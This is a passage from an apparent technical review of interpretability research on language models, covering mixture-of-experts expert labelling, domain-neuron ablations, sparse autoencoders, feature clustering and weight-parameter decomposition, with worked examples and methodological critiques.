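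The search gave the experts some advantages. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, so its best probe was the best of 1,024 candidates, while a dense model had one candidate per layer. Each expert's probe also used only the tokens routed to that expert. The researchers started with equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept, but routing can upset this balance. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert have the concept, a probe that always predicts the concept gets an F1 of about 0.95 without using any neuron. The researchers don't report in the main text whether they rebalanced the tokens after routing.

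Even with balanced tokens, filtering can make a neuron look more selective than it is. For example, a neuron that responds to every closing bracket might be tested as a detector of closing brackets in LaTeX. If the test includes 100 LaTeX brackets and 60 from computer code, the neuron responds to all 160, and its F1 is 0.77. If a router sends only LaTeX to the neuron's expert, the neuron never receives the code brackets and its F1 is 1, although its weights are the same.

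This filtering is part of how the model works, so the neuron's activity does indicate a LaTeX bracket during normal use. But that specificity depends on both the neuron and the router. To separate their contributions, the researchers could send the excluded tokens through the expert and test whether the neuron still distinguishes the concept. They could also apply the same filter to a dense model, testing its neurons only on the tokens that a particular expert would receive.

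### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then treated each expert as a single unit. They measured its activity on a token as the length of its output vector multiplied by the router's weight, which is the size of the change it makes to the residual stream. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Collect the 20 passages on which the expert is most active, along with the tokens that its output most strongly promotes.
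2. Have a language model write a one-sentence description of the expert's role.
3. Give the description to a language model acting as a scorer, with ten new passages on which the expert was active and ten on which other experts in the layer were active. The scorer has to identify which passages fit the description.

The researchers applied this procedure to every expert in 14 layers of three models. Most descriptions had an F1 above 0.8, and scores for Qwen3, the model with the sparsest routing, often exceeded 0.9. A scorer that accepted all 20 passages would get 0.67, so the descriptions are informative, but a score of 0.8 still means many mistakes.

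The experts' roles were narrower than domains such as biology or code. One completed chemical suffixes such as "-amine", another closed LaTeX brackets, and a third promoted the names of Iranian provinces and counties. Some were closer to domain experts, including one active in patents and legal documents.

To test narrowness a second way, the researchers grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of related tokens and compared the tokens each expert promoted with its layer's average. In late layers of OLMoE, the experts differed from the average much more when the clusters were small. Some of this increase is automatic, because dividing a cluster can't reduce the measured difference. But an expert that promoted all the tokens in a broad domain in their usual proportions would show no increase, so the result counts against the idea that experts just cover broad domains.

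The researchers tested whether experts affect the model's predictions as their descriptions suggest. They chose ten experts from each of three layers of OLMoE and generated 20 prompts for each expert from its description alone. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert being tested should become active at the final "the" and promote "room". They then estimated how much each expert in the layer directly raised the target word's score.

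In most cases, the chosen expert was either the largest contributor or among the eight largest. But OLMoE selects only eight of 64 experts for each token and the others contribute nothing, so any selected expert that raises the target word's score at all will be among the eight largest contributors. Being the largest contributor is much stronger evidence, but the main text doesn't report the two outcomes separately. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the chosen expert out 80% of the time.

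This check also doesn't show what would happen if the expert were removed. Another expert might compensate for the loss, or the removed expert might affect the output indirectly through later layers, which its direct contribution doesn't include. Herbst and colleagues recommend treating the labels as tentative and testing them with ablations. A double dissociation between the bracket expert and the chemistry expert, for example, would be much stronger evidence.

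The researchers attribute their success in interpreting whole experts partly to how specific the experts' neurons are. They argue that mixed neurons in a dense layer respond to almost every token, so the output of any large group combines thousands of unrelated computations and is "nearly impossible" to interpret as a whole. An expert has more specific neurons and receives a more coherent set of tokens, so its total output should have a more recognisable role.

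This argument goes beyond their evidence, because the main experiments didn't label any part of a dense model. A whole dense layer would also be a poor comparison, since it processes every token and does the work of all the experts in a mixture-of-experts layer. A fairer comparison would label expert-sized groups of neurons within a dense layer. Zhang and colleagues found groups in the dense model T5 that favoured particular functions, although most neurons in those groups were not specialists.

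Even if a dense layer's neurons are too mixed for groups of them to be interpretable, its functions might still have separate subspaces, as they did in Saha and colleagues' tanh network.

### Domain neurons inside mixed experts

The boundaries engineers build may also differ from those training produces. Zhou and colleagues searched six mixture-of-experts models for neurons that matter for particular domains, using the importance score from their study of training. They divided texts on mathematics, medicine, code, general chat and Chinese into nine groups, most of them separated by whether the text was a multiple-choice question. For each group, they listed the highest-scoring 6.25% of neurons in every layer.

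Lists from different texts in the same group overlapped by 58–74%, depending on the model, while lists from different groups overlapped by 15–24%. The format of the text also mattered. Multiple-choice and other texts on the same subject shared an average of only 35% of their top neurons across several list lengths. A neuron's place on the "medicine" list may therefore partly reflect the format of medical exams.

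A domain's neurons were concentrated in some experts but not confined to them. About a tenth of the experts held 53% to 84% of a domain's neurons with the shortest lists, which contained the top 1% of neurons, and 36% to 62% with lists of the top 12.5%. The same expert often contained important neurons for several domains.

This could happen even if an expert's neurons all did the same work and the domains differed only in how often they used the expert. Zhou and colleagues calculated how much the lists would overlap in that case. Suppose one expert supplies 30 neurons to the mathematics list and 20 to the code list. If its neurons had the same order of importance in both domains, all 20 code neurons would also be on the mathematics list. For Qwen3, the predicted overlap between domains was 29%, but the observed overlap was 16%. The overlap was well below the prediction in all six models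 at every list length, so domains tend to depend on different neurons even inside an expert they share.

Differences in vocabulary do not fully explain the gap between overlap within and across groups of texts. Among tokens that appeared in every group, the gap was still at least 74% as large as before. The same token can therefore depend on different neurons in a medical text and a mathematical one.

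To test whether the models needed these neurons, the researchers zeroed the top 10% for each domain. The table shows the resulting scores for Qwen3, along with the effects of zeroing the same number of random neurons or least important neurons.

| Test | Intact | Random 10% | Least important 10% | Domain's top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 87.2% | 84.1% | 89.6% | 0.0% |
| Mathematics | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.4% | 0.0% |
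| Chinese examinations | 83.4% | 80.9% | 83.0% | 29.7% |
| Everyday reasoning | 77.6% | 75.0% | 77.4% | 34.4% |

The model clearly needs the listed neurons for these tests. But the researchers tested each ablated model only on tasks from the matching domain, and they kept neurons in a domain's list even if the model also used them for other domains. A score of zero in programming could mean that the model had lost only its programming ability, or that it could no longer write coherent text at all. Testing the model without its "programming" neurons on Chinese and medicine would distinguish these explanations. This test is necessary because neurons labelled for one domain can also matter for another, as Armstrong and colleagues' "code" neurons did for mathematics.

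Ablation can also raise a test score without improving a model's knowledge, as one exception in Zhou and colleagues' results shows. An older Qwen model improved from 14.6% to 46.4% on a medical test after it lost its neurons for medical multiple-choice questions. The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, and the ablation changed its preferred answers.

The researchers also used their importance scores to make models smaller, by removing either neurons or whole experts. In GLM-4.7-Flash, removing a quarter of the neurons left an average score of 71.9% across 11 tests, while removing a quarter of the experts left 69.0%. In Qwen3, removing half the experts left 60.8%, compared with at most 52.7% for removing half the neurons. Any set of whole experts is also a set of neurons, so an ideal choice of neurons could never do worse than a choice of experts. The Qwen3 result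 therefore shows that importance scores for single neurons can miss what happens when many are removed together, not that experts are the better unit.

These results are compatible with the narrow roles that Herbst and colleagues found. An expert that closes brackets may use different neurons for brackets in mathematics and in code. It may also have other roles that its label omits, because the label describes only the passages on which the expert is most active. Scoring the labels on a random sample of the tokens that reach each expert would help distinguish these possibilities.

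### Clean neurons or sparse routing

Sparse routing might make neurons cleaner, which in turn makes the expert interpretable. Alternatively, it might give each expert a narrow range of text, which independently makes the neurons cleaner and the expert interpretable. Models with sparser routing tended to have both cleaner neurons and more accurate labels, which fits either explanation.

The labelling method is a reason to doubt that clean neurons are necessary. It uses the text an expert processes and the output the expert adds, but not the activity of any neuron inside it. Two experts with the same router and the same output for every input would therefore have the same evidence for their labels, even if one had clean neurons and the other had mixed ones. However, an expert's nonlinearity limits how freely its neurons can mix without changing the output, so clean neurons may still help training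 find an expert with a coherent role.

Clean neurons aren't sufficient for a coherent expert either. An expert could contain one neuron for LaTeX brackets, one for chemical suffixes and one for Iranian counties. Each would be easy to interpret, but no short description of the expert would cover all three. An expert is coherent when its neurons work on related inputs or produce related outputs, which the router can help bring about. Sparse routing is therefore the more likely explanation for the labels, though clean neurons may contribute.

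Researchers could first test the effect of grouping without training a new model. They could divide the neurons of an existing mixture-of-experts model into random groups the size of an expert, add up each group's outputs, and label the groups in the same way as the experts. Each neuron would be as clean as before, so if the random groups' labels were much less accurate than the experts' labels, clean neurons alone could not explain the accuracy of the experts' labels.

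A second experiment would hold routing constant and change the neurons. The researchers would record which experts a trained model uses for each token, then train new copies that must follow the same assignments. They would penalise selective neurons in some copies but not others, as Leavitt and Morcos did in image classifiers. Single-neuron probes on the same tokens would test whether the penalty had made the neurons more mixed. For a fair comparison, the copies would need to predict text about equally well.

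The researchers would then label the experts and remove them one at a time. If the experts with mixed neurons had equally accurate labels, and removing them impaired the labelled functions just as selectively, an expert would not need clean neurons to be interpretable. If their labels were less accurate and the damage less selective despite the same routing, clean neurons would have an effect independent of the routing.

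## Features and weight components as the specialised units

A weaker claim is that neurons can be mixed, but modules still need specialised units of some other kind. If so, researchers must break a network into small pieces that each do one thing before they can find modules by grouping the pieces. These pieces could be directions in a layer's activity, usually called features, or parts of the network's weights.

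### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe another network's activations using a few features at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The method works as follows:

1. An encoder multiplies the activations x by a set of weights eᵢ for each feature, adds a constant cᵢ and applies a ReLU, so fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ). There are usually many more features than neurons.
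2. The values fᵢ form a sparse code. Most are zero for any one input, and the others measure how strongly each feature is present.
3. A decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, so x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … (plus a constant).
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise a loss, |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …). The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises active features, and λ sets how heavily.

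The penalty determines which directions training favours. If only a₁ is present in the four-neuron layer rotated across functions, with a value of 4, the activations are (2.83, 0, 2.83, 0). A feature along a₁'s direction can reconstruct them with a single value of 4, at a penalty of 4λ. If the features were the neurons, reconstruction would take two values of 2.83, at a penalty of 5.66λ. Training therefore favours a₁'s direction, although the autoencoder is given no description of function A.

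This depends on a₁ often occurring without b₁. If both always had a value of 4, neuron 1 would be 5.66 and neuron 3 would be zero. The penalty would then be 5.66λ using neuron 1 as the feature, compared with 8λ using separate features for a₁ and b₁.

Sparsity can also make features in superposition recoverable, as Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified model in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*.

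Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the activations of one layer of a model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Changing features' values changed the model's behaviour in ways that matched the features' labels. However, Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked rigorous methods for checking whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

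### From features to groups

A feature for one bridge is far narrower than a function such as writing code, so researchers who want modules have to group features. In an early study, *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped about 16,000 features from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They split 50,000 documents into 256-token blocks and recorded which features were active in each block. They then scored every pair of features by how often both were active in the same block, and used a clustering algorithm to group the features based on these scores.

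The score that worked best was the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Suppose that in 100 blocks of text, features a₁ and a₂ are each active in 40, and both are active in 35. Then 5 blocks have only a₁, 5 have only a₂ and 55 have neither, so

φ = (35 × 55 − 5 × 5) / √(40 × 60 × 40 × 60) = 0.79

If b₁ is also active in 40 blocks but shares only 4 of them with a₁, their score is −0.5. The algorithm would therefore put a₁ and a₂ together and b₁ elsewhere.

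When Li and colleagues divided the features into two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. Adding a third group mostly split the English features into those for short messages and dialogue and those for scientific papers. Features in the same group also tended to point in similar directions. The match between the groups and clusters based on direction was 954 standard deviations higher than when they shuffled the cluster labels.

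That result rules out chance, but it doesn't show that the model depends on the first group for code and not for English. Features can occur together simply because documents have topics. Armstrong and colleagues had the same problem with academic subjects.

Grouping features by co-activity also fails when two functions are always active together. In Saha and colleagues' motion-colour networks, every trial contains both motion and colour evidence, so the features for both could all be active at once. Grouping by co-activity can also separate features that belong together but are rarely active at the same time.

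*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies the second problem. Language models often represent a concept that varies continuously, such as temperature or the day of the week, along a curve or surface. A sparse autoencoder can represent this shape with a small group of features that are active together everywhere on it. It can also "tile" the shape with features that each cover one region, like separate detectors for cold, mild and hot. Those detectors are rarely active on the same token, so grouping features by how often they are active together would put them in different groups.

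In practice, Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two, with some regions divided too finely and others covered by several redundant features. They therefore grouped features using an Ising model, a tool from physics that estimates how strongly each pair of features tends to occur together or exclude each other. They tested this method on artificial data made from known shapes in a 128-dimensional space, using an autoencoder with 512 features. The groups matched the true shapes, even when single features did not represent them neatly.

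They also tested whether such curves affect a model's behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, they gradually moved the activations from the average for one value of a concept to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. This is causal evidence that the model uses the curve. The experiment doesn't test the feature groups, because the intervention used averages of the original activations.

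These results are some evidence against the weaker claim. A detector for mild temperatures is specialised, but Bhalla and colleagues argue that some features can be understood only as part of their group. They also warn that features with mixed selectivity make this kind of grouping unreliable, so features with less mixed selectivity would still help.

### Dictionary size and random seeds

The most common objection to learned features is that they depend on the size of the dictionary, the set of features that the autoencoder can use. A larger dictionary tends to split a broad feature into several narrow ones. In the extreme case, it could have a separate feature for every training example, which would reveal nothing about how the network works.

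Splitting is especially misleading when searching for modules, because it can make a shared part of the network look like two specialised ones. Suppose neuron 1 detects digits and neuron 2 detects dates. A digit in a sum gives the activations (3, 0), and a digit in a date gives (3, 3). An autoencoder with the features "digit" and "date" would need both to describe the second input, at a penalty of 6λ. If it instead learned "digit in a sum", with the direction (1, 0), and "digit in a date", with the direction (1, 1), it would need only one feature for that input, at a penalty of 4.24λ, so training pushes the autoencoder towards the split.

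The table shows the activation of neuron 1, which the rest of the network uses for both functions, after various removals.

| Removed | Sums | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 |
| The feature "digit in a sum" | 0 | 3 |
| The feature "digit in a date" | 3 | 0 |
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the two features separately produces a perfect double dissociation, although both functions depend on the same neuron. This happens because the encoder activates each feature only on some inputs. Setting "digit in a date" to zero can't affect sums because the feature is already zero in sums. A fairer test would apply the same removal to every input. For example, removing the direction (1, 1) from all activations would also reduce neuron 1 from 3 to 1.5 in sums.

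Another objection is that retraining the same autoencoder from a different random seed can produce different features. Bhalla and colleagues reply that this is to be expected if concepts are curves or surfaces, because many sets of features can cover the same shape equally well. Two runs might divide temperatures at different points and still represent the whole range. If so, researchers should check whether groups of features from different runs cover the same subspace, instead of matching individual features. This is a reasonable defence of sparse autoencoders, but it makes groups of features more dependable than individual features, and the weaker claim requires the reverse.

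### Dividing the weights

Features describe the results of a network's computations, whereas the weights perform them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore proposed dividing the weights themselves into components, each of which can include weights from anywhere in the network. They make three demands:

- The components must add up to the original weights.
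- As few components as possible should be needed for any one input.
- Each component should be as simple as possible, which means using few directions and few layers.

The earlier triangle, in which two neurons represent three features, shows what this looks like. The weights that create the representation form a matrix with one column per feature:

W = [1, −0.5, −0.5; 0, 0.87, −0.87]

We can write W as the sum of three components, each of which keeps one column of W and sets the others to zero. An input with one feature needs only one component. Each component is simple because it reads one feature and writes along one direction. The components for features 2 and 3 each use both neurons.

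If an input contains only feature 2, removing the weight component for feature 1 leaves the measurement of feature 2 at 1, but removing the direction of feature 1 from the activations lowers it to 0.75. The weights can therefore have separable parts even where the activations overlap. The separation is incomplete, because when both features are present, removing the component for feature 1 also removes its interference with feature 2, raising the measurement of feature 2 from 0.5 to 1.

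Braun and colleagues' attribution-based parameter decomposition uses the gradients of the output to estimate how much each component matters for a given input. It then keeps only the most important components and trains them to reproduce the network's output.

Researchers tested a method for splitting a network's weights into components. Their test network had 50 neurons and had learned to approximate 100 functions, one for each input: yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). The network could have computed 50 of the functions with one neuron each and left out the rest, but it spread each function over several shared neurons. The method found a component for each of the 100 functions, and each component used nearly the same neurons as the original network did for that function.

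Braun and colleagues tested these components by removing half of them at random. The output usually changed little if they spared the component for the active input, but the error rose sharply if they removed that one too. The separation was imperfect, since a few components also contributed to a second function. In another network, with 25 neurons in each of two layers, the method found components that spanned both layers, but more of them mixed two functions.

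This is further evidence against the composition claim. Each function can be removed fairly selectively by removing parts of the weights, even though the functions share neurons. But the networks were tiny, the researchers chose the functions in advance, and the method needed a lot of computation and was very sensitive to its settings.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reduced the computation the approach needs by starting with the simplest pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction within a single weight matrix. A second network predicts how important each piece is for an input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, and requires the output to stay the same. For example, multiplying a piece with an importance of 0.2 by any number from 0.2 to 1 must not change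 the output. A penalty keeps the predicted importances low. Researchers can later form larger components by grouping pieces that the original network uses together.

The stochastic method also corrected an earlier result. Braun and colleagues had divided the 50-neuron network's output weights into about 100 components, one per function. The stochastic method found 50 pieces that were nearly always important together, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as one large component that serves every function. They attribute the earlier result to a poorly chosen number of active components. The stochastic method still depends on its settings, since it also divided the output weights into roughly one piece per function when they made the penalty on importance too strong.

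Requiring the pieces to add up to the original weights is supposed to prevent the splitting seen in sparse autoencoders. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues took a small network with five features and inserted a layer that only copied two numbers. The method could use up to 20 pieces for each matrix, but it found just two for the copying layer and five for the features.

### Weight components in a language model

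*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) later applied this approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Training used both random removals and an adversary that searched for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal did the most damage.

Requiring every combination to be harmless means that two neurons like the earlier pair, whose effects on function B cancelled out, would both count as important for B. This requirement also rules out a decomposition that works like a lookup table, with a separate piece for each training example, because leaving the other pieces switched on would ruin the output.

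The method found 9,972 active pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces by a factor of eight, the number in use (by a slightly different count) stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. They compared this with transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. The number of features transcoders used grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

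Many weight components had recognisable roles, and some spanned multiple attention heads. Removing one component reduced attention to recent tokens in several heads. In another test, the model had to close an angle bracket and gave the correct symbol a probability of 0.547. Removing one of two components lowered this to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. Much of the probability moved to other closing symbols, which suggests that these components help choose the type of bracket rather than detect that one is due.

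The researchers also edited by hand a piece that was active at the start of emoticons. They changed the direction it wrote, which made the model predict a surprised face. Ordinary fine-tuning with 947 examples did this with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they deliberately chose an easy case.

The decomposition leaves out a good deal of the model's ability. When the model used only the pieces with an importance above zero, its predictions were about as good as the original model's had been 12% of the way through training. The adversary could also still find harmful combinations. The difference between the original and altered predictions (KL divergence) was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness may not be desirable, since an adversary can exploit tiny effects in parts of the network that hardly matter, but they don't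 know how much robustness is enough.

These experiments provide good evidence for small specialised units, but less for modules. The researchers developed a method for grouping the pieces into larger components, but rarely used it because most pieces were interpretable on their own. The method considers only pieces that matter at the same token, so it could miss a function that detects an opening bracket at one token and closes it at another. To show that the pieces form a module for code or grammar, researchers would have to remove a whole group and test the effect on other functions, as Han and colleagues did with neurons.

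### Whether modules need smaller specialised units

Saha and colleagues' method separated motion and colour into two subspaces without first finding a specialised direction inside either one. Researchers therefore don't have to identify smaller specialised units before identifying a module.

The subspaces may still contain specialised directions, even if nobody looked for them. Suppose a network stores an angle as a point on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace, so that 60 degrees is (0.5, 0.87). Removing the first axis leaves (0, 0.87), which a later layer would decode as 90 degrees. If no other function uses the subspace, this axis is causally specialised for storing the angle, and so is every other direction in the plane. But none of these directions has a narrower function than the whole plane, and we call them specialised only because they lie inside it.

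The direct search therefore places specialisation at the level of the subspace. A functional module is specialised by definition, but the definition requires nothing of the module's parts. So if the weaker claim means only that some unit in the network must be specialised, it is true, but only by definition.

The bottom-up methods don't always need specialised pieces either. In the toy network, the 50 pieces of the output weights had no separate roles, and Bushnaq and colleagues recognised them as one component because the network used them together. That component served all 100 functions, so it wasn't a module for any one of them, but its pieces, like T5's neurons, could be grouped without a label for each.

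Small specialised units are still useful for finding functions that nobody thought to look for. Saha and colleagues had to choose two functions and collect examples of each, whereas a sparse autoencoder or a weight decomposition needs only the network and ordinary inputs. A developer checking whether a model has learned something unexpected can't collect labelled examples of it in advance.

Researchers could compare the two approaches on the motion-colour networks. Grouping features by co-activity would probably fail, because motion and colour evidence are always both present. Weight components might work better, because the network should depend on its colour components mainly when it has to report colour. If removing a group of those components had the same effects as removing the colour subspace, two very different methods would have found the same module.
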